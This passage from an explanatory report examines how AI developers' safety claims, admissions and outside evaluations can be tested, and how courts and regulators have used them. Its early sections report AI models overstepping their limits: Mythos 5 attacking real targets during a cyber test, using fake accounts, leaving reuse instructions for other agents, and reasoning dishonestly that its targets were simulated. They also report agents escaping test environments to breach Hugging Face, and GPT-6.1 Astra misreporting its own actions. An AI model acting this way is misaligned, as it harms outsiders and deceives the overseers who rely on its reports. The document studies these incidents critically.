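Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports nine runs out of 43, so the two organisations agree on the basic count. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to misbehave, a difference as large as nine in 43 against one in 35 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But that calculation assumes the runs were independent, and they were not, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Nine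 in 43, or 21%, is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in this way.

Both organisations investigated further and published their findings on 23 October. Anthropic restarted the model from a particular point in the record of the attack to see what it would do next. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. Because every replay started from that point, the results show a marked difference between the models but not how often a model would get that far by itself. In AISI's original exercise, most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

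AISI's researchers rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. These problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers showed similar results.

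The researchers also gave the model a summary of earlier work that they had changed to say the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attacks did not become less frequent. The model's mistakes also ran in one direction. It never wrongly argued that a simulated target was real, though a merely confused model would be expected to do so sometimes. AISI called this pattern motivated reasoning.

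Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that evaluators should treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning suggests it believed the situation was simulated. The invalid justifications for that belief make this advice more convincing, because the belief is a poor excuse if a model adopts it to finish the task. The invalid justifications also mean that people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning can't take its stated reasons at face value.

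AISI and Anthropic each had a motive to blame the other. In August, AISI admitted that it had allowed internet access, had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live, and hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people. It also admitted misconfiguring some runs, so that the agent wrongly believed it had to go beyond the task's intended scope to solve it. But AISI said the misconfiguration couldn't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

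Anthropic pointed out that the safeguards were off, but it still described the model's conduct as severely dishonest. This agreement is more convincing than two favourable reviews would be, since each side accepted a finding that was bad for it. However, both relied on records of the same runs, so they aren't independent confirmations of what happened.

Their accounts differ more in how reassuring they are. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. This may well be true, but AISI's exercise can't confirm it because AISI had not used those systems. An outside reviewer could check the claim by running the recorded actions through Anthropic's monitoring and counting how many it flagged.

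XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes another disagreement, over whether newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. AISI (2026) found that newer models attacked less and also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement should carry over to ordinary work if it came from training, but much of it could disappear outside tests if it came from suspicion. Either would lower the attack rate in a simulation, so a low rate there can't show which explanation is right.

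OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testers had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. Like AISI and Anthropic, OpenAI stressed that testers sometimes lower the safeguards and that such tests do not show how its public products ordinarily behave. That is a fair point about the products, but it is less reassuring about what might happen inside a laboratory, where researchers regularly run models with fewer safeguards.

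### Admissions that cost OpenAI something

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but in late September it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short in staying within the scope of what it was authorised to do and in how it told users about the work it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose its actions.

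The flaw was linked to an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early, but that it sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools and services when this could be unsafe. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would have shown the improvement but not these problems.

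This admission is stronger evidence than most because OpenAI delayed a product and told customers that one of its models had misreported its own work. Outsiders couldn't have tested the model, so they would probably never have found out. Reviewers had complained that developers don't say which results would change their conclusions. The delay shows that a bad result on OpenAI's alignment tests can stop a release.

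OpenAI also benefited from shelving the model. Its agents had caused several incidents that summer, and Rai notes that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had joined calls that month for slower development and stronger safety measures. Shelving a model made those calls more credible. But OpenAI could have improved its image without giving up a flagship release, which suggests that it cared about more than appearances.

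Two months later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and reported that, in two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles than its predecessor did. This admission also went against OpenAI's interests, though less so, since the model was on sale and had mostly good results on other alignment tests. The flaw sounds similar to the poor communication that counted against GPT-6.1, but it may have been milder or easier to correct. To tell whether the model had improved or OpenAI had relaxed its standard, a reader would need both models' results on the same tests and the threshold at which OpenAI would have held GPT-6.2 back.

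The shelved model also shows a gap in system cards. Developers publish them for models they release, so outsiders normally don't learn about the faults of an unreleased model, even if employees use it every day. METR tried to fill this gap with its review of internal models.

### Payment, access and the right to publish

An outside reviewer can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. But companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to their models and provide free tokens, the units of text that customers normally pay for. METR also tests some released models without the developer's help, including two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developer can't disrupt those tests by withdrawing cooperation, but METR can't see confidential information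 or internal models.

A reviewer's right to publish matters at least as much as payment. Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit reports to the company for review and approval. Under the 2026 pilot, the four companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to comments. The companies still decided which of their own confidential facts the report could include, so METR could publish a harsh conclusion but not always the evidence for it.

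Even a government tester may depend on the companies' goodwill. AISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements, so it can't insist on testing them. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released that model in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The release came about a month after AISI had published its account of Mythos 5's behaviour, but the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic was retaliating. AISI had shut down related evaluations and cut its staff's access to the most capable models after the incident, and may not have been ready to test a new one.

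Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI and now runs a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that nobody forces developers to work with outside experts. "They kind of write their own rules," he said. Brundage has an interest in more auditing, but METR's description of its own agreements supports his claim. A reviewer who needs a company's permission to do future reviews has a reason to be tactful.

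Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports seldom describe how the evaluators were chosen and paid, so readers often can't judge how serious these conflicts are. METR's long account of its own compromises is unusual, and it doesn't mean METR is less independent than evaluators who publish no such account.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Reviewers also depend on employees who can explain the documents and say what is missing from them. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dispute that followed was partly about what employees may tell outside reviewers.

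In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation.

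The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* quotes the researchers' accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave the reason as "the way I communicated with METR", but only verbally and without saying what was wrong. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and believed the real reason was months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni reported being told that the reason was talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied leaking intellectual property. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside groups.

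OpenAI gave a different account in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter. It also said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It did not specify what the three had done.

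Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, writes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers. Mowshowitz is critical of the company, and public opinion is weak evidence about a personnel file nobody outside has seen. The researchers' account is more specific, but they may not know everything the investigation found. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it couldn't discuss, since employers generally keep such matters private. Outsiders can't tell from the published evidence which account is right.

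The effect on outside reviews depends less on who is right than on what other employees now believe. If they think a frank conversation with METR could end their careers, they will say less, and reviewers will be able to infer less from hearing no bad news. Even by OpenAI's account, the company employed close colleagues of a reviewer, and those colleagues misjudged or ignored the limits on what they could share.

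Clear written terms would help with both problems. Anthropic agreed to a METR investigation of four other incidents, in which a misconfiguration had connected its models to the open internet during cybersecurity tests. Under the terms, METR has access to transcripts, and Anthropic's staff can share confidential information with it. Employees who know in advance what they may disclose can answer a reviewer's questions without guessing how their managers will react.

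### Proposed remedies

The simplest proposals ask reviewers to describe their work better. In May 2026 OpenAI published guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). In a later post, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company listed what evaluators should increasingly disclose:

- the system they tested
- its access to tools, and the software around it
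- how they elicited its abilities
- the resources available
- how they checked the results

This would have helped in several of the disputes over benchmark scores by showing whether two testers had tested the same thing. Readers would also learn that AISI had turned off the cyber filters and allowed internet access. But a complete description of a test can't establish that a company's safeguards work or that its conclusion about risk follows from the results. OpenAI also wrote the guidance for people who evaluate OpenAI, and the published list covers how they test a model but not who pays them or who approves their reports.

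Audit cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, would cover those matters. An audit card is a short account of who carried out an evaluation, what they examined, what access they had, and how they protected the process from outside influence. A card for METR's pilot would help a regulator or journalist quickly find the silent exits and the redaction rules. It would not show whether METR's conclusions were right. An evaluator could also fill in the card inaccurately, so readers would still be relying on an organisation's statement about itself.

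Developers and their critics both want outside assessments, but sometimes for different purposes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes assessments that "confirm or provide additional evidence" for safety claims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise lists confirming claims, adding independent methods and supplementing a company's expertise as purposes of such assessments. A biologist who spends four days testing a model may provide excellent additional evidence without confirming the company's overall claim. If the developer mentions the biologist beside that claim, readers may wrongly think the biologist confirmed it.

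In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. The levels range from limited audits of a particular system over a fixed period to continuous checks that could detect deliberate deception by the company. They proposed the first level as a baseline for developers of advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

At the first level, auditors have limited access and rely heavily on what the company gives them. They could confirm that a system performed as the company claimed in a particular test, but they would probably miss a risk that the company had left out of its documents. At the second level, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. They could then check, for example, whether staff follow a safety policy or whether monitoring covers all internal agents. A company determined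 to mislead them might still succeed.

The third and fourth levels are meant to make such deception progressively harder. The fourth would be strong enough to support an international treaty, where each side assumes that the other might cheat. It would require access that no leading developer has granted, and would make auditors an attractive target for spies. Even with complete access, auditors could verify only what the company knows and does. They couldn't reliably determine how a model behaves when it isn't being tested if nobody has a reliable way to find out.

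METR's pilot is hard to place at a single level of this scheme. METR's access to internal models and confidential information went well beyond that of a limited test, but participation was voluntary and any company could leave without the public knowing. If the auditor reported only a level, without something like an audit card, readers could miss that difference.

Leading developers pledged in September 2026 to use outside auditors, and some governments are starting to require audits. In its statement about the dismissals, OpenAI said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, was committed to embedding them in the company, and would announce details within weeks. An embedded assessor could watch how people make decisions and notice when a policy isn't followed in practice, which an assessor who visits for five days with a list of test questions can't do. But an embedded assessor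 would also work among the company's staff, perhaps for years, and might come to see the company's compromises as normal. The contracts would have to specify whether assessors can publish findings that the company dislikes, whether the public will be told if an assessor leaves early, and which employees can speak to assessors without asking permission.

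## Complaints and court cases that used developers' statements as evidence

Regulators and courts can order a company to hand over documents that it has not agreed to show outside reviewers. Someone usually has to make a case from public information first, and developers' own publications are an obvious source.

### The complaint about GPT-4

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. On 30 March the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy nonprofit in Washington, asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate the company and halt further commercial releases of the model. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices.

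CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) takes much of its evidence from the card. The table gives some examples.

| What OpenAI reported in the card | What CAIDP used it to argue |
|---|---|
| The model could reproduce "harmful stereotypical and demeaning associations" for some groups | GPT-4 is biased |
| It could lower the cost of some steps of a cyberattack | It is a security risk |
| It "maintains a tendency to make up facts", often more convincingly than earlier models | It deceives consumers |
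| Forecasters expected a six-month delay and a quieter launch to reduce racing between developers | OpenAI went ahead despite a known danger |

CAIDP concluded, about both bias and deception, that OpenAI had released GPT-4 "with full knowledge of these risks". It also objected to OpenAI's disclaimers, writing that it would be unconscionable for a company in any other market to sell a product with so many known risks and disclaim responsibility for them.

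The quotations are mostly fair, but CAIDP chose them to support its case. For example, it quoted OpenAI's passage about racing but left out the sentence explaining that worry about racing was one reason OpenAI had spent months on safety work before the launch. The forecasters were asked about competition between AI companies, so their answers have little to do with whether GPT-4 would harm the people who bought it.

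### From admission to knowledge

CAIDP argues that OpenAI knew about a risk because it had described the risk in writing, and that releasing the model anyway was unfair or deceptive.

The card is excellent evidence for the first step, because OpenAI wrote, dated and published it. Nobody disputes the release. But the conclusion doesn't follow from these two facts alone, because companies sell many useful products with known risks. Carmakers, for example, sell cars knowing that some will crash. One would also need to know how often the harm happens, how bad it is, what the company did to prevent it and what benefits the product brings.

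CAIDP set out two legal tests. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Neither test depends on whether the company knew about the flaw. A published warning may even help the company under both tests, since it is harder to accuse a company of hiding a flaw that it has described in detail. That defence is weaker if the warning was only in a long technical document that hardly any customers read.

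The argument also penalises developers for disclosing flaws. If two developers sell models with the same flaw and only one reports it, only that one gives its opponents a statement to quote. In the same complaint, CAIDP criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-4's size and training data. The law firm O'Melveny pointed out in *Advocacy Group Files Complaint Urging FTC to Halt GPT-4* that CAIDP faulted OpenAI's transparency while quoting extensively from its reports.

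The earlier Bayes' rule example assumed that a company with the flaw would admit it 30% of the time. If fear of lawsuits cut that to 10%, the public would learn of the flaw from the company a third as often. Silence would also be even weaker evidence against the flaw, lowering readers' estimate of its probability from 50% to 48% instead of to 42%.

Staying silent about a model's flaws doesn't protect a company completely. If a lawsuit reaches discovery, the other side can usually demand internal emails and test results, and a company that knew of a flaw and hid it will look worse than one that published it.

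Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person generally can't use a company's later safety repair to prove that the company had been negligent, partly because companies might otherwise avoid making repairs. The rule doesn't cover published descriptions of the fault, so it wouldn't stop someone from using a developer's system card as evidence of negligence.

It is better to judge an admission by what the company did next. An admission that a model gives dangerous medical advice is strong evidence against a developer that then advertises the model for medical questions without fixing the problem. It is evidence of care if the developer instead restricts the model and tells customers about the flaw.

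### The FTC's inquiries of 2023 and 2026

In July 2023 the press obtained a 20-page demand for information that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC asked for:

- all advertisements and public statements about the capabilities and accuracy of OpenAI's products
- everything the company had told the public about their limits and risks
- research on how well consumers understood them
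- complaints that a model had caused any of the harms listed as "safety challenges" in the GPT-4 card

*Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*, from another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, begins its list of those harms with hallucinations.

In the last request, the FTC used the card more carefully than CAIDP did. OpenAI had written that certain harms could happen, and the FTC asked whether they had happened. OpenAI's admission would matter a great deal if the company had received many complaints about a risk it had described and had done nothabout them.

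Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to the FTC's demand in a letter on the committee's website (2023). He noted that the card's challenges include "harms of representation" and "disinformation", and argued that Congress hasn't banned such harms and may not have the constitutional power to do so because they involve speech. He also asked what evidence of a violation the FTC had before it sent the demand. This is a fair objection to treating a developer's list of concerns as a list of offences. It is weaker against the questions about advertising, since the FTC routinely handles false claims about products.

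CAIDP presents the demand as a result of its complaint. On its web page about the case, *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023), CAIDP writes that the demand "closely traces" the issues it had raised. The issues do overlap, but CAIDP and the FTC were both working from the same system card, so they would probably have raised similar issues anyway. On 10 July, three days before the news broke, CAIDP was still complaining that the FTC had not acknowledged its filing.

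The FTC's 2023 inquiry is the best-known attempt to use a system card against its developer. No charges, settlement or findings from it appear to have become public, and it is unclear whether the FTC formally closed it.

The FTC opened a new investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in summer 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed incidents in which their agents escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. In October the FTC subpoenaed both companies for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

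The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person with knowledge of the inquiry who said the FTC had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The investigation therefore can't have started as another case of punishing a company for admitting a problem, though the disclosure may have sped it up. The FTC also reportedly plans to send demands to other AI companies later, which would mean that companies that reported nothing have to answer questions too.

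### State lawsuits against OpenAI

State governments have also used OpenAI's publications against it. In June 2026, Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's consumer protection law. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment, in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". Florida concludes that OpenAI has known for years that its product advises users on how to commit dangerous acts.

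This is again CAIDP's inference, and it has a similar gap. In the same report, OpenAI described its efforts to reduce the problem and said that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than its predecessor. That doesn't show that OpenAI did enough, but a court would need to consider it. The report also describes a model from 2023, while most of the deaths and crimes in the complaint involve later versions of ChatGPT.

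Florida also relies on an OpenAI admission that doesn't apply to at least one person in its complaint. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o and acknowledged that the updated model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Florida quotes this about the model used by several people in the complaint, including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April, about two weeks before OpenAI released the update. Earlier versions of GPT-4o may well have been too agreeable as well, but OpenAI's admission was only about the updated version.

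Florida also makes an argument that doesn't depend on what OpenAI knew. It says the company's advertisements show ChatGPT helping to run a farm, fix cars and manage people's health without mentioning that the chatbot can be wrong. If that is accurate, OpenAI disclosed the errors to researchers in its technical documents but left them out of its messages to ordinary customers. A contradiction between a company's advertising and its own reports is better evidence of deception than an admission alone, and a developer can avoid such a contradiction without publishing less.

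Florida overstates some of its evidence on accuracy. It cites the broadcasters' study of AI news answers as showing that about 45% of inquiries "produce errors and misrepresent news content", but that figure also includes answers with other problems, such as poor sourcing.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). According to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*, the states accuse OpenAI of misleading users about whether it had tested ChatGPT's safety adequately. To win on this point, they would have to show what OpenAI told users about its testing and how that differed from the testing it did. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

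All nine lawsuits contain allegations that OpenAI can contest, and the complaints themselves don't establish that it broke the law.

### Accuracy complaints in Europe

European privacy law gives people a different way to challenge a chatbot's false statements about them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and gives people a right to have errors in their data corrected. A person can complain about a false statement without showing that anyone believed it or that it cost them money.

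In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed a complaint in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that it could block certain information, but only by also blocking other information about the person.

OpenAI had made a similar admission a year earlier. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT gave inaccurate answers about people. When OpenAI restored the service in April, it offered to delete inaccurate information but said that correcting it was not technically possible at the time.

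This kind of admission is more damaging than a general warning about errors, because the GDPR gives people a right to correction, and a company that says it can't correct its data is close to saying that it can't comply. OpenAI could argue that a model doesn't store a birthday to correct, only numbers it uses to generate text, or that deleting the answer is a reasonable substitute. The second argument seems unlikely to satisfy someone who wants ChatGPT to give the right date.

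In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. OpenAI said the answer came from a version of ChatGPT that couldn't search the web. A newer version with search no longer repeated the story, but noyb objected that the false data might remain in the model.

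noyb also argued that a notice about possible mistakes doesn't excuse a false accusation of murder. A taskforce of European data protection authorities had taken much the same view in May 2024. It reported that warning users about unreliable output was useful but not enough to comply with the accuracy principle. The taskforce's report was preliminary and doesn't bind the courts. Neither of noyb's complaints has led to a widely reported ruling, so it remains uncertain how much accuracy the law requires of a language model.

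The Italian case led to a fine but didn't establish how reliable developers' statements are either. In December 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million, mainly because the company had used personal data for training without a proper legal basis and hadn't been open enough about it. The Garante also found that OpenAI had failed to report a data breach and to check users' ages. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed.

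An Italian court annulled the fine in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base usually takes the lead, and OpenAI had made Ireland its base in February 2024. The court didn't rule on the merits, so the annulment doesn't clear OpenAI of the Garante's findings, but the fine can no longer be cited as proof that OpenAI broke the law.

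### Two rulings on warnings

Developers warn users about errors partly for legal protection. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia in May 2025, the warnings helped.

The case began when Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covers guns, used ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. When he pasted in parts of the text, the summaries were accurate. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the document. It replied that it couldn't open links, but when he tried again, it produced a summary. In that summary, the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl was suspicious, found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and never published it.

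Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and the judge ruled for the company without a trial. The ruling had several grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI warned users about errors, ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link, and he had seen it invent things before.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about those that remained.
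- Walters was a public figure, so he had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He couldn't.
- He had suffered no actual harm.

The warnings mattered most for the first ground and somewhat for the second. Walters would have lost even without them, because the other two grounds were enough to defeat his claim. The case therefore does not show that a warning under the text box protects a developer from every defamation suit.

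The judge's reasoning on the third ground also bears on CAIDP's argument. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT sometimes makes things up, and had said so publicly, but that isn't the same as knowing that a particular statement about a particular person is false. OpenAI's openness about errors helped it in this case.

By contrast, the Munich Regional Court rejected a similar defence a year later. On 28 May 2026, it held Google liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, even though users could have checked the sources (case 26 O 869/26).

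The facts of the cases explain part of the difference. In Georgia, only one reader saw the false statement, and he didn't believe it. The chatbot had already told him that it couldn't read the document. AI Overviews appear at the top of an ordinary search page, where many people see them without choosing to use a chatbot. The linked sources offer little protection if few readers open them, and the experiments on readers give little reason to think that many do. Readers who do open them may still be unable to check the claim, since in Oumi's test Overviews often linked to pages that didn't fully support them.

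American and German law also differ. American defamation law protects speakers strongly, especially against claims by public figures, and normally requires the claimant to prove some degree of fault. In Germany, someone harmed by a false statement of fact can generally get a court to prohibit it without proving fault, although damages usually do require it. Much of what defeated Walters's claim, such as the lack of evidence of negligence, would therefore matter less to a German court deciding whether to prohibit a statement.

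German courts also distinguish between a company's own statements and those it passes on from others. A search engine that lists someone else's web page is usually responsible only after it learns of a clear violation. Google has a weaker claim to that protection for an Overview, because its own system writes the text. The Hamburg Regional Court had already taken a similar approach in September 2025, when it issued a preliminary order against Elon Musk's company xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok about a campaign group's funding.

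The Georgia and Munich decisions don't settle whether warnings protect developers in the United States or Germany. Both came from courts of first instance, so they don't bind other courts, and the Munich ruling was open to appeal. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that it says falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it lost customers as a result. If it can prove that, its case could end differently from Walters's, which lacked both readers who believed the false statement and financial harm.

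### A hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000

A developer takes a different legal risk when it gives a precise number for its product's accuracy. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals AI software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. At least four large Texas hospitals had been giving it patient data.

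The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated the company Pieces and alleged that its accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied this, and the two sides settled in September 2024 without a fine. Pieces agreed that for five years it would explain what such figures meant and how it had calculated them, or have an independent auditor check its claims. It also agreed to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

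The settlement didn't establish the true rate, and it contains no finding that Pieces lied. But one can calculate how much evidence the advertised figure would have required. Suppose the true rate of severe errors is *p* and someone checks *n* outputs chosen at random. The chance that none of them contains a severe error is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, this chance must be no more than 5% when *p* is exactly 1 in 100,000. Solving for *n* gives

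*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 299,600

So someone would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. This follows from the statistical rule of three, in which the number of checks needed is about three divided by the error rate. If the reviewers did find errors, they would have to check more outputs.

| Severe errors found | Outputs to check for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 |
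|---|---|
| 0 | about 300,000 |
| 1 | about 474,000 |
| 2 | about 630,000 |
| 5 | about 1,050,000 |

If a clinician needed five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, 300,000 checks would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A more realistic study of 10,000 summaries that found no severe errors would support only a claim that the severe error rate is below about 3 in 10,000, 30 times the advertised limit.

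A company whose claim was true could easily fail this test. If the true rate were 1 in 200,000, half the advertised limit, a check of 300,000 outputs would have a 78% chance of finding at least one severe error. The company would then need a larger sample to support its claim.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they missed half of the severe errors, they would need to check 600,000 outputs. Clinicians reading fluent summaries in a hurry could plausibly miss that proportion. An automated checker could cover far more outputs, but the company would have to show that it almost never misses a severe error.

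The definition of "severe" may matter more than this arithmetic, because a company can get a very low rate by counting only errors that would put a patient in immediate danger. The meaning of the rate also depends on the unit counted. If the 100,000 refers to individual statements and a summary contains 20 of them, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about one severe error in every 5,000 summaries. The requirement to publish definitions and methods therefore helps hospitals, which can then ask how many outputs the company checked and compare the answer with the table.

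### What Cruise told the public and its regulators

Pieces' figure was hard for outsiders to check, but government records later contradicted what Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, had told the public.

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise told reporters that its car had braked hard to reduce the impact, but didn't mention the dragging. It kept giving the same account after staff had learned what happened. Later, a law firm hired by Cruise found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October.

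California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The DMV said that the video Cruise first showed it ended when the car initially stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. In 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million to settle with the federal road safety agency over incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid $500,000.

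Investors sued GM and Cruise for securities fraud, alleging that the companies had misled them about how autonomous and safe the cars were. To win such a case in the United States, investors generally have to prove that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that they lost money as a result. Optimistic statements about the future are usually not enough, and Cruise's conduct after one crash doesn't prove that its earlier claims about the technology were false.

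Still, the records of the crash are much stronger evidence of what a company knew than a system card is. When OpenAI reported that GPT-4 makes up facts, it disclosed a general risk that might or might not harm a particular customer. Cruise's staff knew a specific fact about the crash, and the company left it out of its account. Outsiders could establish this because the law required Cruise to report crashes and regulators had the power to compare its account with the video.

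## Laws that require disclosures and punish false ones

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to report on their models. When a company can choose what to publish, readers can't tell whether a test result is missing because it was bad or because the company never ran the test. If the law requires a summary of the results, a company that publishes nothing is breaking the law, which gives readers a much better reason to be suspicious.

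Penalties for false statements can also make true ones more convincing. In the earlier invented example, a company with a good model would give a reassurance 95% of the time and a company with a bad one 80% of the time, so the reassurance raised a reader's belief that the model was good from 50% to only 54%. If fear of a penalty made the company with the bad model give it only 40% of the time, the reassurance would raise that belief to 70%. Whether real laws have this effect depends on which statements they cover and how likely the authorities are to catch a false one.

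### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that includes this information meets the reporting requirement.

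The law forbids a developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models", or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer has to meet both conditions, so an honest belief based on careless testing wouldn't be enough. But a carefully reasoned conclusion that the risk is low would be lawful even if it turned out to be wrong.

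Legislators added this exception late, in amendments that also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. If the state caught one false statement in ten, the expected fine for making one would be at most $100,000, or about 7% of one day's revenue for the smallest of the large developers. The lawsuits and bad publicity after a finding of deception would probably deter a company more than the fine. Smaller frontier developers must also obey the ban on false statements about risk, but the law sets no fine for them.

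A large developer can also be fined for failing to follow its own framework, and the good-faith exception doesn't cover that. Because the developer writes the framework, it can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. It can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

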